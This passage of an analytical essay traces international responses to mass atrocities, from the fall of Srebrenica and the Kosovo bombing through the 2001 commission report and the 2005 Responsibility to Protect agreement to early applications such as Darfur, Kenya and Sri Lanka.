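On 8 July a Serb tank drove up to the same post. Karremans asked again, and the UN command in Sarajevo preferred to withdraw the crew. The crew had a working anti-tank rocket, but their company commander judged that using it would endanger them. As they drove away, a Bosniac soldier at a roadblock fired on their vehicle and killed one of them. Crews at other posts feared the same, and several chose to go into Serb custody rather than retreat through Bosniac lines. By the next evening the Serbs held 30 Dutch soldiers.

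Boutros-Ghali met his senior commanders in Geneva on 8 July, but nobody mentioned the attack. They learned how serious it was the next morning. Janvier and Akashi then ordered Dutchbat to block the roads into the town, which it did with about 50 soldiers and six armoured vehicles. They warned the Serbs that NATO aircraft would act if the Serbs attacked this position. The Serbs tried to go around it. Annan thought the wording of the warning might have led the Serbs to believe that air power would protect only the peacekeepers, and that they could attack the Bosniacs freely.

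In New York on 10 July, the Secretary-General's representative wrongly told the Security Council that the Serbs had stopped shelling the town and that Bosniacs, not Serbs, had fired on a UN vehicle. He did not mention the rejected requests for air support, apparently because nobody at headquarters knew of them. That evening Serb infantry advanced again, and the Dutch fired flares and warning shots over their heads. Karremans asked for aircraft. Janvier put off the decision, and then the fighting paused and it was dark. Around midnight Karremans told the Bosniac leaders to expect massive air strikes at dawn unless the Serbs withdrew, and to keep away from the front line.

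No air strikes came at dawn. Officers in the enclave thought the strikes had already been ordered, while their superiors were waiting for a new request. The aircraft had been flying since six and had to return to Italy to refuel. Akashi approved the strikes around midday, and at about 2.40 p.m. NATO dropped two bombs on Serb vehicles. By then Serb soldiers were already in the town. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister asked the UN to call off further attacks, and the bombing stopped.

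### The separation of the men

About 25,000 people, mostly women, children and the elderly, fled to the Dutch base at Potočari, north of the town. Some 5,000 got inside. Between 10,000 and 15,000 others, nearly all men, set off through the woods towards government-held territory. Perhaps a third of them were armed.

Mladić arrived on 12 July with buses for the women and children. His soldiers pulled the men and boys out of the crowd, saying they wanted to question them about war crimes, while Dutch soldiers helped guide people to the buses. That day and the next, other Serb units captured thousands of men from the column in the woods. They shot hundreds in a warehouse at Kravica on 13 July, then took the remaining prisoners to schools, fields and a dam, where they killed them in groups over several days. On 14 July, as the largest executions began, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt,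 was meeting Mladić and the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević. The UN General Assembly puts the dead at at least 8,372, according to Global Issues' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024).

### What the inquiries concluded

Annan rejected the idea that the UN should have stayed neutral. Boutros-Ghali had written in 1994 that impartiality was the key to UNPROFOR's humanitarian work, and that UNPROFOR compromised its impartiality when it took on tasks that thwarted one side's military aims. Annan criticised "an institutional ideology of impartiality even when confronted with attempted genocide". He thought the UN had been wrong to say repeatedly that it would use air power only as a last resort, and to accept the daily shelling of the safe areas. He argued that the Council owed Bosnia some protection because it had imposed an arms embargo that prevented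 the country from defending itself. His main lesson was that a deliberate campaign to expel or murder a people "must be met decisively with all necessary means".

It is harder to establish whether force would have saved Srebrenica. Serb documents and officials indicate that the attack began with limited aims, and that commanders decided to take the whole enclave only after they saw that UNPROFOR would not stop them. If so, an air strike on 6 or 8 July might well have saved the enclave. But a March 1995 order from the Bosnian Serb leadership had already called for making life in Srebrenica unbearable, so an early strike might only have delayed the attack.

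Events later that summer support Annan, with some caveats. At a meeting in London on 21 July, Western governments threatened heavy bombing if the Serbs attacked Goražde, the last eastern enclave, and the UN soon let its military commander approve air strikes. The Serbs left Goražde alone. After a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market in late August, NATO bombed Serb positions for about two weeks, and a peace agreement followed within three months. But by then the UN had removed the peacekeepers whom the Serbs could easily seize, and Croatian and Bosnian armies were advancing on the ground. The campaign still gave Western governments confidence and influenced NATO's decision to bomb over Kosovo in 1999.

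The Dutch inquiry looked more closely at why the Netherlands had sent troops. The government commissioned it in 1996 from the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation (NIOD), which published *Srebrenica* on 10 April 2002. *Srebrenica* described a mission that Dutch politicians had taken on out of humanitarian feeling and ambition, with an unclear mandate and little thought about what would happen if the Serbs attacked. In an epilogue printed in *Militaire Spectator*, the institute's director wrote that the Dutch had undoubtedly assumed the battalion's presence would be protection enough. RFE/RL (2002), a US-funded broadcaster, summarised the findings as a series of avoidable errors by Western and Dutch leaders and Dutch commanders.

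The Dutch cabinet resigned six days later. Some critics still thought the inquiry was too lenient. *Srebrenica Report 'Lets West Off the Hook'*, a commentary from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, criticized the epilogue for leaving out that the battalion had refused to evacuate patients from the town's hospital and had better relations with the Serbs than with the Muslims it was guarding.

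### Who was liable

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica. The Court said this duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. How much the state must then do depends on its capacity to influence the killers, which varies with its distance from the events, its political and other links to them, and what international law allows it to do. The last condition seems important for the protectors at Srebrenica, because the Security Council had authorised states to use air power around the safe areas. Several NATO members had aircraft in range, and the Netherlands had soldiers on the spot. Under the Court's test, these states' duty could have been substantial, but the Court did not decide this because Bosnia had sued only Serbia.

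Survivors sued the Netherlands, and in 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutchbat had sent out of its base. A larger case, brought by the Mothers of Srebrenica association, ended in July 2019. According to the court's *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019), the state was not liable for anything Dutchbat did before the evacuation began on 12 July, because the battalion was acting for the UN until then and came under the effective control of the Dutch government only afterward.

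The judges found that by the evening of 12 July Dutchbat knew that the separated men faced a real risk of abuse and execution. They still accepted its decision to keep guiding the refugees gathered outside the base to the buses, because stopping would not have saved the men there, who had nowhere to hide, and the Dutch soldiers were trying to prevent women and children from being trampled. But about 350 men were inside the base, where the Serbs had not seen them, and Dutchbat did not let them choose to stay, although it could have.

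The Court reasoned that even if the men had been given that choice, the Serbs would almost certainly have discovered them and done everything they could to remove them, and that effective outside help was unlikely. It put their chance of escaping at 10 per cent and ordered the state to pay 10 per cent of the relatives' losses. The Hague Court of Appeal had earlier set the figure at 30 per cent (*The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica*, 2017). Neither figure rests on much evidence, since nobody can observe how the Serbs would have treated men who stayed behind. The Court's ruling covers about 4 per cent of the people killed.

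The survivors had no one to sue over the decisions that led to the town's fall, including the refusal of air support. Dutch judges attributed those decisions to the UN, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2012 that the UN was immune from suit in Dutch courts. The European Court of Human Rights upheld that immunity in 2013.

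## From Kosovo to the 2005 agreement

From 24 March to 10 June 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia to force its troops out of the province of Kosovo. Outside powers had gone to war for a threatened population, but without the Security Council's authorisation. Nineteen NATO members were willing to act, and a request for authorisation would have ended in a veto. Nobody had gone to war for the Tutsi of Rwanda in 1994, when the Council was free to act but most of its members did not want to.

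### An air war without authorisation

Albanians made up roughly nine-tenths of Kosovo's population. Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader, had ended the province's self-government in 1989, and the Albanians resisted peacefully for most of the following decade. In 1998 a guerrilla force, the Kosovo Liberation Army, stepped up its attacks on Serbian police, and Serbian forces responded by shelling and burning villages. That September the Security Council demanded a ceasefire under Chapter VII and cited an estimate that the fighting had driven more than 230,000 people from their homes. Russia and China would not agree to the use of force. In January 1999 Serbian forces killed about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. Peace talks in France collapsed in March, when Yugoslavia refused to let a NATO-led force into Kosovo.

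President Clinton announced on the first night of the bombing that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, and allied aircraft mostly flew too high for Serbian gunners to hit them. NATO therefore had no troops in Kosovo to protect civilians from Serbian forces, who killed thousands of Albanians and drove around 850,000 out of the province during the eleven weeks of bombing. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians, and the alliance lost no one in combat. After Milošević gave in, the UN Security Council approved an international force and a UN administration, and most of the refugees returned within a few months. Perhaps 200,000 Serbs and Roma then left, many of them fleeing revenge attacks.

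The intervening states offered little legal argument for the bombing. Britain's ambassador told the Council that force was justified as an exceptional measure to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. When Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, only Belgium argued at any length for a right of humanitarian intervention, and the Court never ruled on the argument because it lacked jurisdiction. On 26 March, Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing and lost by twelve votes to three. The vote did not authorise the bombing, but it suggests that most members did not regard it as ordinary aggression.

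In 2000 an independent commission initiated by the Swedish government judged the Kosovo war illegal but legitimate. It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of Serbian oppression. The commission, chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the former Swedish minister Carl Tham, also found that NATO had failed in its stated aim of preventing mass expulsions, and that the bombing, though it did not provoke them, had created conditions that made them feasible.

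"Illegal but legitimate" fairly describes many governments' view of the Kosovo intervention, but it is hard to use as a rule. Any state that fails to get the Council's approval can still claim that its intervention is legitimate, and no body exists to check the claim. The Kosovo commission recognised this and recommended that states agree on principles to close the gap between law and legitimacy.

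### Annan's question to both sides

Kofi Annan raised the problem in the General Assembly on 20 September 1999. According to the United Nations' *Assembly Opens General Debate, Hearing from 4 Heads of State* (1999), he contrasted the consequences of inaction in Rwanda with "the consequences of action in the absence of unity" in Kosovo. He asked those who opposed using force without Security Council approval whether a coalition ready to defend the Tutsi in 1994 should have stood aside if the Council had not promptly approved. He asked those who thought groups of states could now act without the Council what would stop others from citing Kosovo as a precedent whenever it suited them.

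Annan had a more encouraging example in East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. After the population voted for independence in August 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army went on a rampage, and in September the Council authorised an Australian-led force. *Two concepts of sovereignty* (1999), an essay Annan published two days before his speech, contrasted this with Kosovo, where states had intervened without seeking the Council's authority. But the Council acted over East Timor only after Indonesia, under heavy diplomatic and financial pressure, agreed to let the force in.

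The replies were as divided as he had expected. Clinton defended the bombing and said that failing to act would have discredited the UN's principles, as the United Nations' *Failure of NATO to Act in Kosovo* (1999) records. Another delegation answered that illegitimate means could only compromise rightful aims, and that coercion should not become a way to punish peoples whom some governments disliked. Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, spoke for many African governments when he described sovereignty as the last defence of weak countries in an unequal world. Most of their countries had been colonies within living memory, and colonial powers had often claimed to be civilising or rescuing people too.

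In his Millennium Report the next year, Annan put the question more bluntly. If humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty, "how should we respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica"? Canada's government set up a commission in September 2000 to find an answer.

### Sovereignty as responsibility

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty had twelve members. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, chaired it. The other members included Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Vladimir Lukin of Russia and Klaus Naumann, a German general who had held a senior NATO post during the Kosovo war. The commission consulted more than 200 people in cities from Maputo to Beijing. Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, came out in December 2001 and gave the later commitment its name.

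The commission's main step was to reframe the debate among governments over whether states had a right to intervene. The commissioners thought that wording put the interveners' claims ahead of the victims' needs, ignored what should happen before and after a war, and made anyone who objected sound inhumane. They also dropped the phrase "humanitarian intervention," partly because relief workers resented the use of "humanitarian" to describe bombing.

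In its place the commission proposed that sovereignty is a responsibility, an idea Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat, and Roberta Cohen, an American human rights specialist, had developed in the 1990s. A government is responsible for its people's safety and welfare, and it answers to its citizens and, through the UN, to other states. Its officials are accountable for what they do and fail to do. When a population is suffering serious harm that its government is causing or is "unwilling or unable" to stop, the rule against intervention gives way and the responsibility passes to the wider community of states.

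The argument appeals to governments that care about sovereignty because it treats them as the primary protectors and lets them keep outsiders away by protecting their own people. It does not settle who decides that a government has failed. The commissioners admitted this, writing that new language could make agreement easier but did not change the underlying moral, legal and practical disputes.

The commissioners divided the responsibility into duties to prevent, react and rebuild. They gave priority to prevention, which ranged from aid and fairer trade to mediation and the threat of sanctions. They cited an estimate that governments had spent about $200 billion on seven major interventions in the 1990s and could have saved $130 billion by acting earlier. Such figures depend on guesses about which wars prevention would have stopped. After Rwanda, they thought governments' complaints of too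 little warning were more often an excuse than an explanation.

The duty to react covered sanctions, criminal prosecution and, in extreme cases, force. The duty to rebuild applied especially after the use of force. Interveners would have to protect everyone in the territory, including the group associated with the former oppressors, against what the commission called "reverse ethnic cleansing", which had just happened in Kosovo. They would also have to disarm or reintegrate fighters, restore courts, get the economy working, and hand power back to local people as soon as they could. The commissioners considered reviving a form of UN trusteeship for collapsed states, but expected governments to resist it as an intrusion and doubted that anyone would pay for it.

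### The six tests for force

A military intervention had to pass six tests. The *just cause* test required serious and irreparable harm, either "large scale loss of life" or large-scale ethnic cleansing. It did not require genocidal intent, and it could apply to starvation after a state's collapse or a natural disaster that a government would not deal with. Outside powers could use force before the killing began if there was clear evidence that it was coming. The commissioners excluded racial discrimination, the jailing of opponents and military coups, saying that these might justify sanctions but not war.

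The 2001 report *The Responsibility to Protect* deliberately did not specify how many deaths counted as large scale, and predicted disagreement only in marginal cases. Kosovo in March 1999 was arguably such a case. Serbian forces had killed perhaps 2,000 people over the previous year, and most of the killing and expulsion came after NATO began bombing. A government that opposed intervention could have argued that the threshold had not been reached, while one that favored it could have cited Bosnia as evidence that it soon would be.

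*Right intention* meant that the main purpose had to be to halt or avert suffering. The commissioners did not demand pure motives, since a government may need some national interest to persuade its voters to accept the expense and the casualties. To test intentions, they suggested asking whether several countries were taking part, whether the region approved, and whether the people to be rescued wanted the intervention. Overthrowing a government was not a legitimate aim in itself, although disabling its capacity to harm its people might be necessary. The two are hard to separate when the army that runs the government is also doing the killing.

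*Last resort* did not require interveners to try every peaceful measure, but they needed reasonable grounds for believing that the untried ones would fail. *Proportional means* limited the scale, length and intensity of the operation to the minimum needed to protect people. *Reasonable prospects* required a fair chance of success and consequences unlikely to be worse than those of doing nothing. The commissioners accepted that this criterion would rule out war against any permanent member of the Council and probably against other major powers. They answered the charge of double standards by arguing that being unable to intervene in every case was no reason never to intervene.

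That reply is sound, but the prospects test still makes a population's chance of rescue depend on its persecutor's strength. The test also applies to how a protector fights. NATO's plan in Kosovo, an air campaign with no ground force ready, had poor prospects of stopping expulsions in the short term. The commission seems to have had this kind of campaign in mind when it wrote that protecting the intervening soldiers could not become the principal objective.

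The remaining test was *right authority*. The commissioners thought no body was better placed than the Security Council to authorise force, and wanted interveners to ask for its approval every time. They also backed a code of conduct under which permanent members would not veto a resolution with majority support to stop a humanitarian catastrophe, unless their vital interests were at stake. They said a senior representative of one of the five permanent members had suggested the idea. The exception left an obvious gap, since each member would presumably decide for itself what its vital interests were, and Russia might well have claimed one in Serbia.

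### If the Council is blocked

The commission proposed two fallbacks. The first was an emergency special session of the General Assembly, which could meet within 24 hours of a request under a 1950 procedure called "Uniting for Peace". The Assembly could only recommend action, and would need a two-thirds majority to do so, but the commissioners thought such a vote would give an intervention a high degree of legitimacy. They doubted that many cases could win two-thirds of the Assembly after failing in the Council, though they thought Kosovo and Rwanda conceivably might have.

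The other fallback was for a regional organisation to act inside its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards. West African states had intervened this way in Liberia and Sierra Leone in the 1990s, and the Council later gave its approval. Neighbours know a crisis better and have more reason to care, but the commissioners noted that they are also wary of intervening because they could become targets of intervention themselves. NATO's bombing fitted this model badly because Yugoslavia was not a NATO member.

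Beyond that, the commissioners offered only a warning. They believed that no proposal could win consensus if it accepted interventions as valid without approval from either the Council or the Assembly. But they told the Council that if it stood by during a "conscience-shocking" slaughter, coalitions or single states would probably act without it, perhaps for worse reasons and with less restraint. If such an intervention met all the tests and succeeded, the UN's standing might suffer lasting damage. The commissioners disagreed about how much freedom to allow such interventions, and their warning can be read as either permission or disapproval.

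They also wrote that permanent members that insist on keeping the veto have a weaker claim to act outside the UN when another member uses it. NATO had three such members in 1999.

### Iraq and the road to the summit

The report appeared three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had little to do with it. A year later Crisis Group's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2002) complained that terrorism had captured policymakers' attention and that states still had no agreed rules for a Rwanda or a Kosovo. (Evans ran Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation.)

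The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 did more direct harm to R2P. The United States and Britain justified it mainly by weapons of mass destruction, and when none were found, they relied more heavily on Saddam Hussein's cruelty. Thomas Weiss, who had helped lead the commission's research, wrote for E-International Relations that the war was temporarily a "conversation stopper" for R2P, because critics became suspicious of any humanitarian case for force. Evans argued at the time that the invasion did not meet the commission's tests. Saddam's worst massacres had happened at least twelve years earlier, and nothing on that scale was under way in 2003, so the invasion clearly failed the tests. But the invading governments had not consulted them, and that was the more important lesson for sceptical governments in Africa or Asia.

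Later in 2003, Annan appointed a High-level Panel, with Evans among its members, to repair the damage to the UN's security system. In December 2004 the panel endorsed a collective responsibility to protect, which the Security Council would exercise by authorising force as a last resort. The panel kept five tests for the use of force, close to the commission's, but dropped the commission's alternatives to Council authorisation. It also asked the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of genocide and large-scale human rights abuse. Annan adopted most of this the following March in the United Nations' *In larger freedom* (2005), and asked the Council to commit itself to the tests in a resolution. He discussed R2P in a separate chapter, on human dignity, apparently so that it would not look like a doctrine of war.

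World leaders were due to meet that September for the UN's sixtieth anniversary, and diplomats had to agree on a declaration in advance. Canada, the European Union's members and several African and Latin American states, including Rwanda, pushed for it to include a commitment to protect. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 had already given it a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In March 2005 its members argued that the Security Council could sometimes approve urgent regional action after the fact.

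The United States did not want to be bound. Bolton, its ambassador to the UN, wrote to other delegations that neither the UN, the Council nor individual states had an obligation to intervene under international law. He asked for changes to make clear that the responsibility in the draft was "not of a legal character". He also wanted to delete a reference to preventing incitement, because of American protections for free speech. According to the press report *Bolton Voices Opposition to U.N. Proposals*, he insisted that leaders should not "foreclose" military action without the Council's authorisation.

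China and Russia, by contrast, wanted any use of force to go through the Council, where each had a veto, though they accepted that states should protect their people. Egypt, Algeria, Pakistan, Cuba and Venezuela were among the states that suspected the idea was a cover for intervention by strong states, and India's ambassador objected until the last days of the negotiations. Almost none of these governments were satisfied with the tests for using force. Washington did not want rules about when it could fight, and others feared that a state could decide for itself that it had met the tests and go ahead. No permanent member would accept a limit on the veto in the declaration.

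The negotiations were still going on when leaders began arriving. Williams (2005), in *The UN declaration of a right to protect people from their governments*, wrote that Bolton had cut large parts of the draft, then had to restore many of them after Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, told him to be nicer to allies. The Hungarian legal scholar Sulyok reports in *Understanding the Responsibility to Protect* that UN officials simply removed the brackets around disputed passages shortly before the summit opened. The General Assembly adopted the document on 13 September and again, with only typographical changes, on 16 September, according to Human Rights Voices' *Resolution on the 2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005). There was no vote. Williams called the outcome a triumph for Annan. *The Responsibility To Protect*, a Yale Law Journal note, pointed out that leaders had made the promise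 while atrocities continued in Darfur, in western Sudan.

### Paragraphs 138 and 139

R2P takes up two paragraphs of the declaration. In paragraph 138, each state accepts responsibility for protecting "its populations" from the four crimes, and for preventing both the crimes and incitement to them. Bolton had wanted to cut the reference to incitement. "Populations" is broader than "citizens", so it includes minorities whom a government refuses to recognise as its own. Sulyok thinks it should also cover foreigners on short visits. Other states "should, as appropriate" encourage and help each state to meet this responsibility.

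The list of four crimes is narrower than the commission's threshold because it leaves out famine, natural disaster and state collapse. It is also wider, because the summit dropped the words "large scale", and a soldier can commit a war crime by shooting one prisoner. A single killing would not be seen as grounds for invading a country, so governments have to decide for themselves how large the crimes must be to justify force.

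The first sentence of paragraph 139 gives the international community a "responsibility" to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means to protect populations. The next sentence, on stronger measures, does not use that word. States say instead that "we are prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council in a timely and decisive manner, which is a weaker commitment than a responsibility to act. Bolton had proposed similar wording, that the United States "stands ready" to intervene in select cases.

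The phrase "on a case-by-case basis" means that action does not follow automatically. Sulyok concludes that the Council need not authorise anything even if all the conditions are met, and that the paragraph creates no new exception to the ban on force. Collective action can mean freezing assets, travel bans, arms embargoes or a no-fly zone, and does not have to be military.

The conditions are that peaceful means are inadequate and that national authorities "are manifestly failing" to protect their people. The commission had written "unwilling or unable". The new phrase is easier to apply in one respect, because outsiders can observe a failure without proving a motive. But by the time a failure is manifest to fifteen governments, many people may have died. In Rwanda, half the victims were dead within two weeks. The commission had expressly allowed force before the killing started. A Council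 that wanted to act early could still argue that preparations for a massacre are themselves a manifest failure, but a reluctant one can always wait for more evidence.

| Point | 2001 commission | 2005 summit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, whatever the cause | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity |
| When outsiders may use coercion | The state is unwilling or unable to protect its people, or is attacking them | Peaceful means are inadequate and the authorities "are manifestly failing" |
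| What outsiders take on | A responsibility to prevent, react and rebuild | A responsibility to use peaceful means, and readiness to do more, case by case |
| Tests for force | Just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects, right authority | The four crimes, inadequate peaceful means and Council authority; nothing on intention, proportion or prospects |
| Veto | Permanent members should not block majority-backed action unless their vital interests are involved | Nothing |
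| If the Council is blocked | General Assembly, or regional action with later approval | Nothing |
| After an intervention | Security, justice and economic recovery | Nothing |

The agreement's list of crimes partly covers the just cause test, and its reference to peaceful means is a weak version of last resort. But the agreement dropped the tests that govern how an intervention proceeds once it has begun, including the warning against overthrowing governments as an aim. The summit did promise preventive help for countries "under stress before crises and conflicts break out", though Weiss complained in E-International Relations that leaders had set rebuilding aside or folded it into prevention.

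Paragraph 139 also does not explicitly ban action without the Council. Leaders declared what they were prepared to do through it and left the rest to the Charter. The United States could therefore say that it had not ruled out acting without the Council's approval, while China and Russia could say that the Charter's prohibition on the use of force had not changed.

### A promise that binds no particular state

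The commitment is political because of its form and wording. Leaders did not sign a treaty, and General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Edward Luck, who advised the UN Secretary-General on R2P, noted for the Stanley Center, an American policy foundation, that a state's duty towards its own population was already law. The duty of outsiders has much less basis in law, apart from the obligation to prevent genocide under the 1948 convention.

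It is also unclear who the "international community" is. It may mean all states or, as Sulyok points out, it may also include international organisations, charities and companies. When a duty falls on everyone, each can easily leave it to the others. In 1994 the Council voted to enlarge the force in Rwanda, but almost no government sent troops. Had paragraph 139 existed then, every government could still have declined without breaking its word.

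The case for accepting this is that the alternative was no agreement. The summit worked by consensus, so a handful of determined states could have kept R2P out. The United States would have rejected a binding obligation, China, Russia and much of Africa and Asia would have rejected intervention without the Council's approval, and the permanent members would have rejected a limit on the veto. The commission had said in 2001 that consensus on unauthorised intervention was impossible, so diplomats did not simply invent this excuse afterwards. In return, every government accepted that the mass killing of its own people was a legitimate concern of other states, which many had denied over Kosovo six years earlier.

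Some of what they gave up probably mattered less than it seems. Agreed tests for using force would not have produced soldiers for Rwanda when no capable state wanted to send any. The 2001 commission had not named who should go either, and it too left the duty with "the broader community of states". Losing the proposal to restrain the veto was more serious, because it was the only one that would have applied directly to a case like Kosovo, where states were willing to act and a permanent member stood in the way.

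The African Union's members, a smaller group, agreed to more in their treaty than governments did at the 2005 summit. They consented in advance to intervention on their own territory, which no government did at the summit. But the treaty gives the Union a right to intervene without obliging it to do so.

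## First uses, 2006 to 2010, and two objections about incentives

The African Union already had about 7,000 troops in Darfur when the Security Council first tried to apply R2P to a war. Rebels from the region's non-Arab groups had attacked government posts in 2003, and Sudan's government responded by bombing villages and arming Arab militias, the Janjaweed, to drive people out. UN officials later estimated that up to 300,000 people had died, mostly of hunger and disease, and more than two million had fled their homes. The worst of the killing came in 2003 and 2004, before the summit.

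On 31 August 2006 the Council passed Resolution 1706, citing the summit commitment. It approved a UN force of up to 17,300 soldiers for Darfur and allowed it, under Chapter VII, to use force to protect civilians. The resolution also invited the consent of Sudan's government, which was itself attacking civilians. President Omar al-Bashir refused, and the force never deployed because no government was willing to fight its way in.

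A year later Bashir accepted a joint UN and African Union force, partly under pressure from China, which bought much of Sudan's oil. The Council authorised about 26,000 soldiers and police, but the force began work in January 2008 with around 9,000, most of them African Union troops already there. Sudan rejected several contingents from outside Africa, and no country supplied the two dozen helicopters the UN had requested.

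### Kenya and Georgia

Kenya's crisis moved much faster. After a disputed presidential election in December 2007, supporters of the rival candidates attacked each other along ethnic lines, and the police shot protesters. More than 1,100 people died, and several hundred thousand fled. Kofi Annan, who had left the UN a year earlier, arrived in January to lead an African Union mediation team. The United States threatened to ban obstructive politicians from travelling there, and other donors hinted at cutting aid. On 28 February President Mwai Kibaki and his rival, Raila Odinga, agreed to share power, and the violence largely stopped.

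Annan said afterwards that he had seen the crisis in terms of R2P. The label may not have made much difference, since African mediators would probably have gone to Nairobi without it. Kenya was also a favourable case because its politicians depended on foreign aid, trade and visas, and each side could get most of what it wanted from a deal. None of that was true of Bashir's government in Darfur.

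Russia used the same language that August to justify a war. Georgia shelled Tskhinvali, the capital of its breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russian troops drove the Georgian army back and advanced deep into Georgia. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country had a responsibility to protect its citizens. Many of those citizens had become Russian only because Moscow had handed out passports in the region over the previous few years. Russian officials also accused Georgia of genocide and said 2,000 civilians had died, but Russian investigators later counted 162.

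The claim did not meet the terms of the 2005 agreement, because these people lived in Georgia and the Security Council had not authorised force there. An inquiry for the European Union, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, reported in 2009 that the genocide allegation was unfounded. It also found that Georgia's attack on Tskhinvali was unjustified, that much of Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence, and that South Ossetian forces had carried out ethnic cleansing against Georgians. Few governments accepted Russia's argument, but Russia faced few consequences for making it.

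### The three pillars

Ban Ki-moon, who succeeded Annan as Secretary-General in 2007, tried to turn the summit's two paragraphs into a programme. His report, the United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect* (2009), came out in January of that year and divided R2P into three pillars:

- Under pillar one, each state protects its populations, "whether nationals or not", from the four crimes and from incitement to them.
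- Under pillar two, other states and organisations help it to do so. They can persuade a government to meet its duty, help it to carry out that duty, build up its police, courts and other institutions, or assist it when it is under strain but before a crisis breaks out.
- Under pillar three, states respond collectively, "in a timely and decisive manner", when a government is manifestly failing to protect its people. The response can be mediation, sanctions or force, but any measure under Chapter VII needs the Council's authorisation.

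Ban wrote that the pillars were equally important and had no set order, so governments did not have to try years of aid before imposing sanctions. He used Kenya to argue that a government that acts early has options besides force and doing nothing. He also admitted that pillar two would be of little use against leaders determined to commit atrocities. He said it suited governments that were weak, divided, or facing an armed group that was committing the crimes. By that description, it could have helped in Kenya but not in Darfur.

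He called pillar three a "responsibility" of member states, although in 2005 they had said only that they were prepared to act. But to reassure governments that feared intervention, he wrote that R2P did not change the law on the use of force and that it covered only the four crimes, not climate change, epidemics or natural disasters. The exclusion of disasters settled an argument from May 2008, when Myanmar's generals obstructed foreign aid after a cyclone and the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested using R2P to deliver it without their consent.

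Ban also asked for better early warning and cautioned that false alarms or selective reporting would damage the UN's credibility. Many of the changes that the Rwanda and Srebrenica inquiries recommended were still incomplete nine years later.

### Sri Lanka, 2009

While governments were reading Ban's report, the Sri Lankan army was closing in on the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that had fought the state since 1983. About 300,000 civilians were trapped with the Tigers on a shrinking strip of the north-east coast. The army told them to gather in "no fire zones" and then shelled those zones, while the Tigers used the civilians as shields and shot people who tried to leave. The army won in May. A panel of experts that Ban appointed reported in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in the final months.

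The UN had withdrawn its international staff from the area in September 2008, after the government said it could not guarantee their safety. UN staff in the capital kept a careful count of civilian casualties, but their superiors declined to publish it. An internal review led by Charles Petrie, a former UN official, concluded in November 2012 that the organisation had failed systemically. UN officials in Sri Lanka had worried that they would lose access for aid if they criticised the government, and headquarters had not given member states a full account of who was doing most of the killing. The Security Council never held a formal meeting on the war. People occasionally raised R2P, but Petrie's team found that governments and officials disagreed so much about its meaning that raising it was useless.

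Sri Lanka's government was fighting a group that many states had listed as terrorists, and it had support from China, Russia and India. Publishing the casualty figures would still have been the easiest form of protection, since it required no vote and no soldiers, but the UN did not publish them.

### The first General Assembly debate

The Assembly debated Ban's report in July 2009, two months after the war in Sri Lanka ended. The Assembly's president that year, the Nicaraguan priest and former foreign minister Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann, openly opposed R2P and compared it to colonialism. He invited the American linguist Noam Chomsky, a longstanding critic of humanitarian war, to speak beside Gareth Evans. Ninety-four speakers took part over three days, some on behalf of groups of countries.

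Most speakers supported the three pillars. Many complained about selectivity, the practice of protecting some populations and not others in comparable danger, and several raised the issue of the veto. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which campaigns for the idea, counted only four states that wanted to reopen the 2005 agreement: Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela. In September the Assembly adopted its first resolution on R2P by consensus, but the resolution only took note of the report and promised further discussion.

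Governments supported pillars one and two because they required little of outsiders and threatened no government. That support is weak evidence that the same governments would have sent troops anywhere.

### A duty that falls on no one in particular

One objection is that a duty shared by all states may not prompt any of them to act. People who condemn the world's inaction over an atrocity usually mean that some state should have done more. The Dutch lawyer Nollkaemper (2015), in *'Failures to Protect' in International Law*, traced the history of this criticism of bystander states. The criticism is hard to direct at any one state, because each can point to another that was closer, richer or better armed.

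In June 2010, mobs in southern Kyrgyzstan attacked the Uzbek minority, killing more than 400 people, and the interim president, Roza Otunbayeva, asked Russia for troops. Her request removed the legal obstacle to sending them, and Russia had an air base in the country. Russia declined, saying the violence was an internal matter, and no other state offered troops.

James Pattison, a British political philosopher, proposed a way to choose who should intervene in *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010). He argued that the duty should fall on whichever agent would be the most legitimate intervener, whether or not it is willing, and that legitimacy depends mainly on how well the agent would protect people. An intervener is also more legitimate if it fights within moral limits, has its own citizens' support, and takes account of what the people it rescues want. In his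 view, humanitarian motives matter much less, and the Council's approval is useful but not essential. If the best-placed agent refuses, the duty passes to the next. In 2010 he thought that NATO was usually the best placed, followed by capable states and regional organisations. He wanted governments to strengthen the regional bodies and, in the longer run, to create a UN force under more democratic control.

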